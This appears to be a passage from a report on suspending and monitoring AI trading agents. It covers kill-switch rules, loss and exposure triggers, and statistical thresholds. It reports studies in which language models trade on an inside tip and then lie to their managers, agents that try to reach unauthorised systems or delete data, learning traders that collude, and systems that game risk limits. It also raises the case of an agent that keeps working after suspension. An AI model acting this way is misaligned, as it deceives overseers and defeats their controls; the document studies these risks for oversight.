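The strictest existing rules deal with market access. SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to US brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker must have automatic checks that reject orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, appear erroneous in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. It must also allow access only to people and accounts it has authorised and, with narrow exceptions, keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control.

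The rule applies to the broker even if the customer's orders come from an AI system. It would probably have caught an order for $500 million of a single company's shares. It wouldn't stop the fund's agent from gradually buying too many bank shares, because each purchase could be well within the fund's means. The broker also has no duty to know the mandate's purpose.

EU law comes closer to requiring a stop button. Investment firms that use algorithmic trading must follow RTS 6, a European Commission regulation. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at any or all of its trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client was responsible for each order. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds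 of the event. Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach somebody who does.

RTS 6 thus partly settles who may stop the trading. Its kill functionality covers only orders that haven't yet been executed, so the fund would keep everything the agent had already bought. Article 12 also doesn't specify who may allow the algorithm to resume. A fund that trades through a broker and isn't a member of the exchange will usually fall outside these duties, although its broker may have to comply.

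The EU AI Act's language on human oversight is broader, but it applies more narrowly to this fund. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks, including to health, safety or fundamental rights.

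In finance, the high-risk list covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Managing a portfolio isn't on the list, so the law won't require a way to interrupt an agent that trades $500 million of other people's savings, though it will require one for a bank's loan-scoring model. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law delayed the high-risk duties, which will now apply to these financial uses from 2 December 2027.

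Guidance is broader but harder to enforce. US bank regulators' model-risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover the fund's agent even if a bank ran it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. Breaching an MAS guideline isn't an offence, but MAS can consider the breach when assessing a firm's risk. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of market regulators, finalised an AI toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026, according to The Asian Banker. IOSCO's texts don't bind firms unless a national regulator turns them into rules.

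The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would take a more direct approach, but it would apply only to the largest AI developers. It wouldn't require an investment manager to be able to stop an agent built on someone else's model. The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez noted that the United States had no federal regime for stopping AI.

### What the FSB changed in October

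The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. There are still 12, and they remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). But in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected even the draft to influence how supervisors work, so a firm that ignores the practices may have to explain why after an incident.

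The FSB's June draft already contained most of what a fund would need to design a suspension. The FSB defined a kill switch as anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the system to people. It said that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and each party in the table above can usefully be tested against these three requirements. For example, the model supplier has the ability to stop the fund's agent but little incentive to protect the fund, while the board has the authority but often lacks the information. The FSB also recommended that firms document who is responsible at each stage and that the staff who monitor a system not be the ones who designed it.

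CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final version calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses of agents and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The June draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, steps outside an agent's original scope and transactions above a certain value, so the final version seems to strengthen that advice rather than introduce a new idea. DIGIT adds that the FSB expanded its coverage of documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

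The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison had some practical value, since a firm that gives each agent its own identity and access rights can cancel them as it would for a departing employee. But it could mislead a board about suspension, because an agent with a goal and a second set of credentials might keep working, whereas a suspended employee would understand that using them was a breach.

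The change also affects how long an approval should last. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' capabilities can change, especially when they get new tools or prompts. Before the fund's agent uses a new tool, the people who may suspend the agent should check that their controls cover that tool.

In an FSB case study reported by DIGIT, testers at a large life insurer found they could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. This is a reason to keep evidence such as logs where a fund's agent can't delete it. If the agent deleted its logs, the people deciding whether to restart it might have little evidence to base their decision on.

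### Testing "The Law of Stop" on the fund

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an AI system sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty is institutional. Perez says a workable stop depends on four things: what people can technically interrupt, who has authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The decision then needs review, and there must be a plan in case the stop fails.

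Suppose by 11:30 one morning the invented fund's agent has bought $4.9 million of shares in each of four banks. The $19.6 million total is within its daily ceiling, but the risk officer suspects the agent is building a large bet on one industry, which would go against the mandate's purpose. The portfolio manager thinks the purchases are sensible.

Under the arrangements proposed here, the officer can block new purchases without anyone else's approval. The evidence needed should depend on how long the block lasts. Reasonable suspicion could justify a block until the market closes, but a longer one should require a finding that the agent has deviated. The portfolio manager can't delay the block, but reviewers consider the manager's view afterwards. The agent's explanation is also worth reading, but it should carry less weight than the order records because the agent's judgement is in doubt.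 A board member from neither team then reviews the decision before the market next opens.

The technical part is harder. If the agent has given work to a helper with its own credentials at a second broker, a block at the first broker won't stop the helper from buying. According to Perez, agents differ from older machines mainly in that control is spread among many parties, and stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The fund could reduce the problem by sending every order through a single gateway, but it would then depend on that gateway.

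Perez also tries to measure how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models from different laboratories classified some 1,400 reported incidents, of which Perez kept 1,213, and found no stop in about 80%. A fund can't use that figure to predict how often its own stops will fail, because a successful early stop often prevents the harm that would have put the case in the data, and the two models may share some errors. For economic harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, but for agentic systems it was mostly technical. An agent that loses a fund's money belongs to both groups, so the fund can't use the result to choose which problem to solve first.

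Perez's survey of 40 AI laws and guidance documents is more directly useful. It covers the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven of the documents contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. The survey concerns AI governance, so it may understate what older financial rules require of trading firms. But two of those rules, RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5, leave much the same gap on when a system may resume.

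Perez also worries about systems that resist being stopped. For the invented fund, this is a smaller problem than a manager who doesn't want to stop the agent, because the agent can't trade unless a broker accepts its orders. An agent that holds the keys to an on-chain treasury can move money without a broker. A legal right to suspend that agent won't help the board unless the smart contract also has a pause function that the board controls and the agent can't remove.

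## Choosing what should trigger a remedy

The risk officer who blocked the invented fund's bank purchases acted on a suspicion, and the portfolio manager disagreed. Written triggers can settle some of these disputes in advance. There are six kinds: losses, exposure, behaviour, inputs, the system's own uncertainty and outside events. The fund needs several kinds because none covers every fault, and a system can make money while it deviates.

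### Losses

A loss trigger fires when the fund's drawdown or its loss in a single day is too large. It catches a large, sudden mistake quickly but is very slow to catch a gradual one. Suppose a fault turns the fund's expected gain of 5% a year above cash into an expected shortfall of 5%. After T years, the fund will be about 10T percentage points behind where it should be. Random variation over the same period has a standard deviation of about 10√T points, so the gap reaches two standard deviations when

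10T = 2 × 10√T, or T = 4 years

Tests of real models support this. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared language models as trading agents and found that a single year-long run wasn't enough to distinguish most of them. In 2022 all six models lost less than SPY, an ETF that tracks the S&P 500, because they held less stock, not because they traded with more skill. A fund with 60% of its money in shares loses about 12% when shares fall 20%, whoever picks them. The agents' trades did no better than random stocks from the same sector. The ranking of individual models is weak evidence because some had only one run per period.

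The fund should measure losses against a simple portfolio with the same proportion of its money in stocks. The custodian can value listed shares from market prices, which makes the reported loss hard to falsify. But when a security rarely trades, whoever supplies its estimated price can hide a loss. A trigger that counts only realised losses is worse, because the agent can avoid it by keeping shares that have fallen.

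### Learning traders that collude without instructions

A trigger based on losses won't catch a profitable deviation. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed speculators were reinforcement-learning programs. Yang (2025), in discussion slides of the same title, describes the setting as a repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. In that game, an informed trader knows something about an asset's value, other people trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total orders. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation.

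An example with invented numbers shows what such traders can gain by holding back. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy in total, and both pay the final price.

| What they do | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Compete: each buys 3,333 shares | $6.67 | $11,100 |
| Hold back: each buys 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |
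| One holds back and the other buys 3,750 | $6.25 | $9,400 and $14,100 |

Both do better when they both hold back, but either can do even better by no longer holding back while the other still does. Holding back also makes the price less informative, because it closes only half of the $10 gap instead of two-thirds. In the simulations, the programs earned more than they would have by competing, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they had no way to agree to do so.

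Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. One is punishment, in which an unexpected price move sets off a period of aggressive trading that makes it unprofitable to stop cooperating. This happens when many investors trade without regard to information and there is little random trading to obscure what a rival has done. The other is a learning bias they call over-pruning. Roughly, a program drops a strategy after a few unlucky results and never gives it another fair try, so programs with the same bias all settle on cautious trading. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), this bias persists even in efficient markets.

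In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. The answer matters a great deal for legal guilt, but the fund's board doesn't have to settle it. The board still needs to know whether the fund's profits come from research or from rivals who happen to hold back, because profits that depend on rivals holding back can vanish when one of them changes its software.

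Since colluding programs trade less than they should, limits on losses and exposure won't catch them. A better signal is an agent that reacts unusually weakly to new information. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes a more direct test, in which researchers forced one pricing program to cut its price and watched the others retaliate. A firm could run a similar test in a simulated market. The test would detect punishment but probably miss over-pruning, because a program can stop experimenting without learning to retaliate.

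All of this evidence comes from simulations of programs that learn as they trade. It is a serious warning for a system like FINQ's, which uses reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about the invented fund's language-model agent.

### Exposure and behaviour

An exposure trigger measures how much of the fund depends on one company, industry or source of risk, and how much the fund has borrowed. The firm's software can calculate both before an order goes out, so the trigger can fire before any loss occurs. The four bank purchases came to $19.6 million, or 3.9% of the fund, and a trigger on each industry's share would have shown the bet growing with every order.

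The weakness of a sector limit is that it relies on how holdings are labelled. If the agent invests in banks, insurers and property companies, the fund may hold three modest positions that all fall when interest rates rise. Calculating the whole portfolio's loss from a rate rise would reveal the problem. Whoever maintains the labels can also falsify the result, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

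Behaviour triggers are based on the agent's activity, including its order rate, turnover, cancellations and use of new instruments or tools, and are often the fastest to fire. The fund's agent makes about 40 decisions a day, so 40 in the first ten minutes would clearly show that something had changed. A burst of cancelled orders may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop, or that it is placing orders to move prices and cancelling them before they are filled. The first attempt to open an unapproved account or use an unapproved tool should be enough to fire a trigger, because no number of such attempts is normal.

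These triggers miss bad decisions that the agent makes at an ordinary pace, such as the bank purchases, which were only four orders in a morning. The agent can also defeat the triggers if the firm counts orders from the agent's own log, so the count should come from the gateway and the brokers.

### Inputs and outside events

An input trigger checks whether the agent's data are recent, complete and plausible. Missing data, like the absent price feed in Citigroup's case, should fire the trigger at once. Stale data are harder to spot because a faulty feed can attach a new timestamp to an old price. The software should also record when each price last changed, and allow for shares that rarely trade. Detecting a shift, where the data no longer resemble those used to test the agent, may take weeks because one unusual day is weak evidence.

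Data can also be fresh, complete and false. Anyone who can publish a page that the agent reads can plant a false story about a takeover, and it will pass every timestamp check. A second data supplier helps unless it buys its data from the first.

Outside events can warn the fund before the agent does anything wrong, and the most useful of these is a change of model version. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that firms log the supplier's model identifier and version with every request, so they can trace a sudden change in performance to an update. They note that an update can alter a strategy's returns without setting off an alarm in any single component.

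This trigger fails if the supplier changes the model but keeps its name. The firm can check for this by giving the agent the same saved market situations every morning and comparing its choices with earlier ones. A language model's choices vary from run to run, so the firm needs to run each situation several times to tell an update from random variation.

Security alerts and market halts should also trigger a remedy. A halt can leave the fund with half of a linked trade, however good the agent is. An alert about a stolen password may be the only warning before a thief starts placing orders. An outsider could also send a false alert to stop the fund from trading, so the firm should confirm alerts through a separate channel.

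### The system's own uncertainty

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the firm asks "Will this news raise the share price?" and allows only "yes" or "no", it can read the model's probability p for "yes" before the software selects an answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

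H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1, its maximum, at p = 0.5 and about 0.47 at p = 0.9. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) calls the confidence derived from these probabilities "inner confidence" and distinguishes it from declared confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is.

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch that runs on inner confidence. They work out the details for a system that detects payment fraud, but recommend the same basis for trading. The switch fires when

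z < τ, where τ = μ − kσ

Here z is the confidence reading for the current decision. The firm calculates the average μ and the standard deviation σ from a period in which people have checked that the system worked properly, and k sets how unusual a reading must be to trigger the switch. The paper suggests that z could be entropy or the distance between a new case and the system's validated training data. Both rise as uncertainty increases, so a firm has to reverse their signs first, or the switch will fire when the model is most certain.

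The paper doesn't test this switch. Its evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had GPT-4o judge whether each of 100,000 news items was good or bad for a company's shares, then checked the answers against how the shares moved that day. GPT-4o was correct about 64.7% of the time in the fifth of cases where its inner confidence was highest, and about 51% of the time, close to chance, in the fifth where it was lowest.

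They also built portfolios from the model's judgements of overnight news. The full portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24, the high-confidence one 5.15 and the low-confidence one −0.39. (The high-confidence ratios were particularly high among small, thinly traded shares, so a $500 million fund shouldn't expect similar results.) Declared confidence brought no such improvement. For the same news item, the model even declared higher confidence when the software happened to select "positive" as its answer than when it selected "negative".

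So inner confidence is informative, and it is available before the order goes out. But a switch that blocks only low-confidence trades would have let through all of the roughly 7,100 wrong answers in the most confident fifth. The least confident fifth had 9,800 wrong answers, and each fifth held about 20,000 items. Share prices are noisy, so no model could have avoided all of these errors.

False evidence can also make the model more confident. If a faulty feed shows a share at half its true price, the case for buying it looks overwhelming. When Chen and colleagues told the model in the prompt that analysts agreed about a company, its confidence rose, so someone who plants text can probably raise it too. If the model was confidently wrong during the calibration period, the switch will treat that as normal. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) warns that token probabilities can greatly understate uncertainty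 because models can be confidently wrong, and that suppliers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities.

If an agent reasons in writing before it acts, it may have already written down its answer by the time the firm reads the probabilities, which then mostly measure whether the final answer matches the one already written. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports this problem in about 87% of cases when two models reasoned first. The evidence from GPT-4o concerns a single short answer, so it may not apply to an agent that plans a trade over many steps. For the invented fund, low confidence is a good reason to look closer, but the other checks are still needed when confidence is high.

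### When the agent misreports its reasons

An agent's own explanation of a trade is a poor basis for a trigger, because the agent may hide its real reason. In a 2023 study, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager under pressure to perform, then gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model traded on the tip and hid its reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

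In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They tested each model alone and as a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third traded and reported. They varied the instructions and the kind of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. They never told the agents to use the tip or conceal it.

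| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Misreported the reason, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept to the false account when asked directly, among those that misreported | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

The middle rows matter most for triggers. Once an agent had made the forbidden trade, it almost never answered truthfully when asked about it. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated examples of honesty and used smaller, honest models to guide them. That cut the last figure for teams from 62% to 15%, which is still far too high for a fund to rely on the agent's word.

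The experiment also counts against splitting the work among several agents in the hope that they will check each other. Teams, in which each agent passed its reasoning on to the next, made the forbidden trade almost twice as often as single agents. This result may not hold for the strongest closed models, which the study didn't include. It also depends on another AI model's judgment of the answers.

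Shkolnikov disputes what such experiments show about motives. The researchers supply the role, the goal and the pressure, so a model may just be continuing the story they gave it. The software also picks each word partly at random, so a false answer can appear even when the model assigns the true one a higher probability. To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov recreated the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured which answer each model assigned the higher probability before the software selected one.

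Both models leaned further towards concealment when the prompt said that the manager didn't know about the tip. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, though it depended heavily on the wording of the question. Prompts that spelled out the tactic of hiding the source, rather than giving only a goal and circumstances that favoured concealment, added another 48 and 24 points respectively. Shkolnikov concludes that a listener's ignorance can affect the answer, but that this doesn't prove the model has a deceptive goal of its own.

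The fund can decide whether to stop the agent without settling that debate, since the trade is illegal either way. The finding about the manager's knowledge is more useful, because if a model is more honest about things its manager already knows, a few test questions with known answers will make it look more reliable than it is. A better trigger compares the agent's report with the gateway's record of every document the agent received before the trade. It fires if the record contains a private message about a merger and the report doesn't mention it.

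### Limits that the system learns to satisfy

A trigger can also become less useful because the system adapts to it. Suppose a firm trains a system to earn as much as possible and subtracts points whenever its VaR is too high. Two trades may be equally dangerous, but if one has a lower measured VaR, training will favour it. Over many rounds, the system shifts towards risks that VaR doesn't capture, even if it has no intention to cheat.

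VaR makes this easy to see. Imagine a strategy that sells insurance against a market crash, using options. It earns $50,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $12 million on the other. Its average daily result is a loss:

0.995 × $50,000 − 0.005 × $12 million = −$10,250

But a 99% VaR excludes the worst 1% of days, and the crash happens on only 0.5% of days, so the measured VaR is zero. About 73% of quarters would have no losing days. In those quarters a loss trigger wouldn't fire, and the system's record would look excellent.

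The same thing can happen with any limit that affects the system's reward. A cap on holdings in one industry encourages the system to buy similar companies classified under another, and a cap on positions at the close encourages it to hold them only during the day. A language-model agent whose parameters stay fixed can also get around limits if it sees which of its orders the software rejects and rewrites them until they pass.

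Aldridge and Krawciw simulate a trading program whose behaviour changes while it stays within its position limit. The program reduces its orders slightly when trading costs rise, but partway through the simulation it becomes six times as sensitive to costs. Its profits needn't fall as a result. A monitor tracks how closely order sizes and costs move together. Over 30 repetitions, the monitor took an average of about 16 periods to raise the alarm when it could only observe orders and costs, and about 5.5 when it could also rerun past decisions with different costs and everything else unchanged. A single run gave 55 and seven periods, but the 55 was an unlucky draw.

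The simulation uses invented data and a single abrupt change. The mathematics behind the monitor also assumes a program that optimises a fixed objective, which a language-model agent doesn't do. The fund can still borrow the method of rerunning old decisions with one input changed, which exposes changes in behaviour that no limit would catch.

It also helps to measure each important risk in two ways, and to keep one measure hidden from the system and out of its reward. For the crash-insurance strategy, the hidden measure could be the fund's loss if the market fell 20% in a day. The firm will need a new hidden measure once it starts training the system on this one.

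### Combining independent signals

Two triggers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about layers of protection for networks of AI agents, and it applies equally to a fund. Suppose two signals each give a false alarm on 2% of trading days. If they are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in ten years. If both depend on one price feed, a single fault can set them off together, and the second signal adds almost nothing.

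However, some events, such as an attempt to use a forbidden account, are serious enough that the fund should act without waiting for a second signal. Others, such as low confidence or an unusual number of trades, happen often enough in a healthy system that a second signal is worth waiting for. The table pairs each signal with one from a different source.

| Signal | Where the data come from | Independent second signal | Enough alone? |
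|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss or drawdown | Custodian's valuation | The loss remains after comparison with a simple portfolio holding the same share of stocks | Only if the loss is extreme |
| Growing concentration | Firm's record of positions and pending orders | Large estimated loss in a crash or a rise in interest rates | Yes, at the mandate's limit |
| Unusual order rate, turnover or cancellations | Gateway and brokers | The agent decides differently when the firm reruns old cases | Only if orders arrive too fast for staff to follow |
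| New instrument, account or tool | Gateway's access log | None needed | Yes |
| Missing, stale or shifted data | Checks at the gateway | A supplier with its own sources disagrees | Yes, if prices are missing |
| Low inner confidence | Model's token probabilities | A different company's model reaches the opposite conclusion | No |
| The agent's report omits something it received | Gateway's record of documents | A person compares the document with the trade | Yes, if it looks like inside information |
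| New model version | Version logged with each request | The agent decides differently when the firm reruns old cases | Yes |
| Security alert | Firm's security staff | Confirmation through a separate channel | Yes, until someone rules it out |
| Market halt | Exchange | The fund holds an incomplete linked trade | Yes, for the affected securities |

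## Setting thresholds: false alarms against late detection

Someone has to decide how large a loss must be to trigger action. If the hypothetical fund's board suspends the agent after every 5% drawdown, it will stop a still-skilled agent about three times a year. Waiting for a 20% drawdown could let an agent that has lost its skill keep trading for four years.

### What each mistake costs

After a false alarm, the fund pays for a review and gives up the agent's expected gains during the suspension. It may also pay trading costs to sell its holdings and buy them back. Late detection lets a faulty agent keep losing money.

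Investors face the same choice with human managers. According to Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025), an investor who dismisses a manager shortly before a recovery makes a temporary loss permanent, while one who keeps a manager who has lost their skill suffers long-term losses. The Research Foundation of CFA Institute (2004) adds that the transaction costs of changing managers needlessly reduce investors' savings.

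A rough formula combines the two costs:

yearly cost ≈ C ÷ T₀ + f × L × T₁

Here C is the cost of one false alarm, T₀ is the average time between false alarms while the agent is healthy, f is the number of faults a year, L is the yearly loss while a fault continues, and T₁ is the average time to detect the fault. A looser threshold lengthens both T₀ and T₁, so the first term falls and the second rises. The formula works only if faults are rare.

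### How long a drawdown takes

Published designs for language-model trading agents seldom include a firm loss limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found six designs with partial loss controls, none of which enforced a fixed limit. One of them, FinMem, adjusts its risk based on recent performance but has no drawdown threshold.

To see what a given threshold implies, treat the fund's value as Brownian motion with drift, a continuous random path. It gains m a year on average, with a yearly volatility of s. Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time to the first drawdown of size d:

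T = (s² ÷ 2m²) × (e^(2md/s²) − 1 − 2md/s²)

If m is zero, this becomes T = d² ÷ s².

The invented fund has m = 5% and s = 10%, so s² ÷ 2m² is 2 and 2m ÷ s² is 10. For a 10% drawdown:

T = 2 × (e¹ − 1 − 1) = 2 × 0.718 ≈ 1.44 years

Another result in the same paper provides a check. Before its first 10% drawdown, the fund climbs on average to a peak 17.2% above its starting value. The trigger fires ten points below that peak, which is 7.2% above the start. At 5% a year, that gain takes 1.44 years.

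| Drawdown | Healthy agent (gains 5% a year) | Agent with no edge (gains nothing) | Harmful agent (loses 5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 15% | 4.0 years | 2.25 years | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 8.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |

Almost nothing can be learned about an agent from a 5% drawdown, because all three kinds of agent take about the same time to reach it. Yet *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, gives 5% below the peak as its example of a stop. A 20% drawdown is better evidence, but it takes years to occur.

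The table measures gains relative to cash and ignores compounding. With compounding, the healthy agent's times for the three larger drawdowns rise to about 1.6, 4.6 and 11 years. The formula also assumes that the firm checks the fund's value continuously. If it checks only at the close, the 10% figure rises from 1.4 to about 1.7 years.

The firm should measure drawdowns on the value of one share in the fund rather than on total assets. Otherwise, when the owners of a tenth of the fund withdraw their $50 million, the software will record a 10% drawdown even though the agent has lost nothing. In *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, Peng (2026) examined 10,395 accounts on Hyperliquid, a crypto derivatives exchange with public records, and found that 65% of the apparent collapses were withdrawals.

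### The best threshold depends on the cost of stopping

Suppose the agent loses its edge about once every ten years, and the fund then misses out on its expected $25 million a year until someone notices. Each year of delay adds $2.5 million to the average yearly cost. The table gives the total yearly cost in millions of dollars for four thresholds.

| Cost of one false alarm | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
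|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million (a day without the agent, holdings kept) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| $2 million (about a month without the agent's gains) | 7.3 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| $10 million (the fund sells everything and buys it back, at 1% each way) | 34.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 11.1 |

As stopping becomes more expensive, the cheapest of the four thresholds rises from 5% to 10% to 15%. A fund can therefore set a tight threshold for a brief pause but should set a much looser one for selling the portfolio. If faults came every five years rather than every ten, the cheapest threshold in the last row would fall back to 10%.

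Nobody has good data on how often trading agents go wrong, so a board should try several values of f and see whether its choice changes. The first row also assumes that a one-day review can tell a faulty agent from a healthy one. If the reviewers have only the returns, they will usually have to guess.

### Changing volatility and fat tails

The formula assumes constant volatility, and its results are very sensitive to that assumption. If the healthy agent still earns 5% a year but volatility doubles to 20%, the average time to a 10% drawdown falls from 17 months to about three. If volatility halves to 5%, the average time rises to 25 years.

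Such swings happen in practice. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two fleets of live agents for six months and found that a slider setting kept leverage fixed while volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. The fleets showed no skill at predicting price direction, so the formula d² ÷ s² applies to them. By that formula, an agent would reach a given drawdown about 32 times sooner if volatility stayed at its highest level than at its lowest.

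A firm that expects volatility to change should simulate calm and turbulent periods instead of using an average volatility. *Three essays on stopping* (2019) shows that one of the model's basic properties, the exponential distribution of a portfolio's peak before a drawdown, holds at every threshold only if m ÷ s² is constant.

The fund could also scale the threshold with volatility, so that a 10% trigger becomes 20% when volatility doubles. That keeps the rate of false alarms roughly stable but loosens the limit when markets are most dangerous, as Citigroup's staff loosened their price control in March 2020. The fund could allow some scaling but add a fixed limit of, say, 25%.

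Fat tails, the extra extreme days in real markets, matter much more for a one-day trigger than for a drawdown that builds over months, when many ordinary days dilute the extreme ones. Suppose the agent stops after a daily loss of $12.6 million, which is four standard deviations. A healthy agent would lose that much about once in 125 years if returns were normally distributed, but about once every 20 months if they had the same volatility and a common fat-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom). Smaller one-day losses are even weaker evidence of a fault, and under the Basel rules bank supervisors count the days on which losses exceed VaR rather than reacting to a single one.

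A price can also jump past a threshold, so a 10% trigger doesn't guarantee that the loss stops at 10%. In the trading records behind *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times what their stops were meant to allow.

### The CUSUM test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would mean little on their own. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and manufacturers have long used it to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

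The firm keeps a running total, S. Each day it takes a new reading x, subtracts the normal average μ and a small allowance k, and adds the result to S. If the total falls below zero, the firm sets it to zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − μ − k)

An alarm sounds when the total, S, exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance makes the total tend to fall while nothing is wrong. Its best value is half the shift the firm wants to detect, according to the lecture slides in University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026). Resetting a negative total to zero prevents a quiet month from offsetting, and so hiding, a later problem.

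Suppose the fund's agent normally makes 40 decisions a day, with a standard deviation of six, and the firm wants to catch a lasting rise to 46 a day. The firm sets k at 3 and h at 30, so each day it adds the number of decisions minus 43 to a running total.

| Day | Decisions | Decisions minus 43 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 37 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | +5 | 5 |
| 4 | 41 | −2 | 3 |
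| 5 | 50 | +7 | 10 |
| 6 | 47 | +4 | 14 |
| 7 | 44 | +1 | 15 |
| 8 | 52 | +9 | 24 |
| 9 | 51 | +8 | 32 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, and a simple limit of 60 decisions a day would have missed the change. The total was last zero on day 2, so the change probably began on day 3. If the daily counts are independent and roughly normal, these settings give a false alarm about once every 930 trading days and detect a rise of six decisions a day after about ten days.

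*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same method to a model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of successive tokens in a prompt, to find text that someone has added to manipulate the model. A fund could use this test to screen the documents its agent reads, although it wasn't designed for trading agents.

### CUSUM on returns

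Philips, Yashchin and Stein applied CUSUM to fund managers in *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers* (2003). They tracked each manager's information ratio, the yearly return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return. With cash as the benchmark, the invented fund's information ratio equals its Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The firm is now watching for a fall in performance, so it reverses the signs and adds to the total when returns are low.

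According to the paper's abstract, CUSUM needs 40 months to detect performance that is merely level with the benchmark, whereas a common claim is that it takes 40 years to determine whether a manager beats it. In Uthaisaad's *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Management*, open-source software based on the paper, the test gives a false alarm every 84 months on average for a good manager with an information ratio of 0.5, and detects a fall in the ratio to zero after 41 months. At a ratio of 0.5, a conventional t-test would need 16 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2, because 0.5 × √16 = 2.

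The last comparison overstates CUSUM's advantage, because the two methods test for different things at different standards of proof. The t-test applies a strict standard to whether a manager has any skill, while CUSUM tests whether existing skill has disappeared and allows a false alarm every seven years.

For the invented fund, a simple drawdown trigger does almost as well as the CUSUM. Set at 18.5%, it also gives a false alarm every seven years on average and detects a lost edge after 41 months. Philips and colleagues say that no procedure is faster than the CUSUM at the same false-alarm rate, but here its calculated advantage is less than two weeks. The advantage is small because a drawdown trigger is itself a kind of CUSUM. It has no allowance to subtract, so it is tuned to detect a change from gaining 5% a year to losing 5%, whose midpoint is zero.

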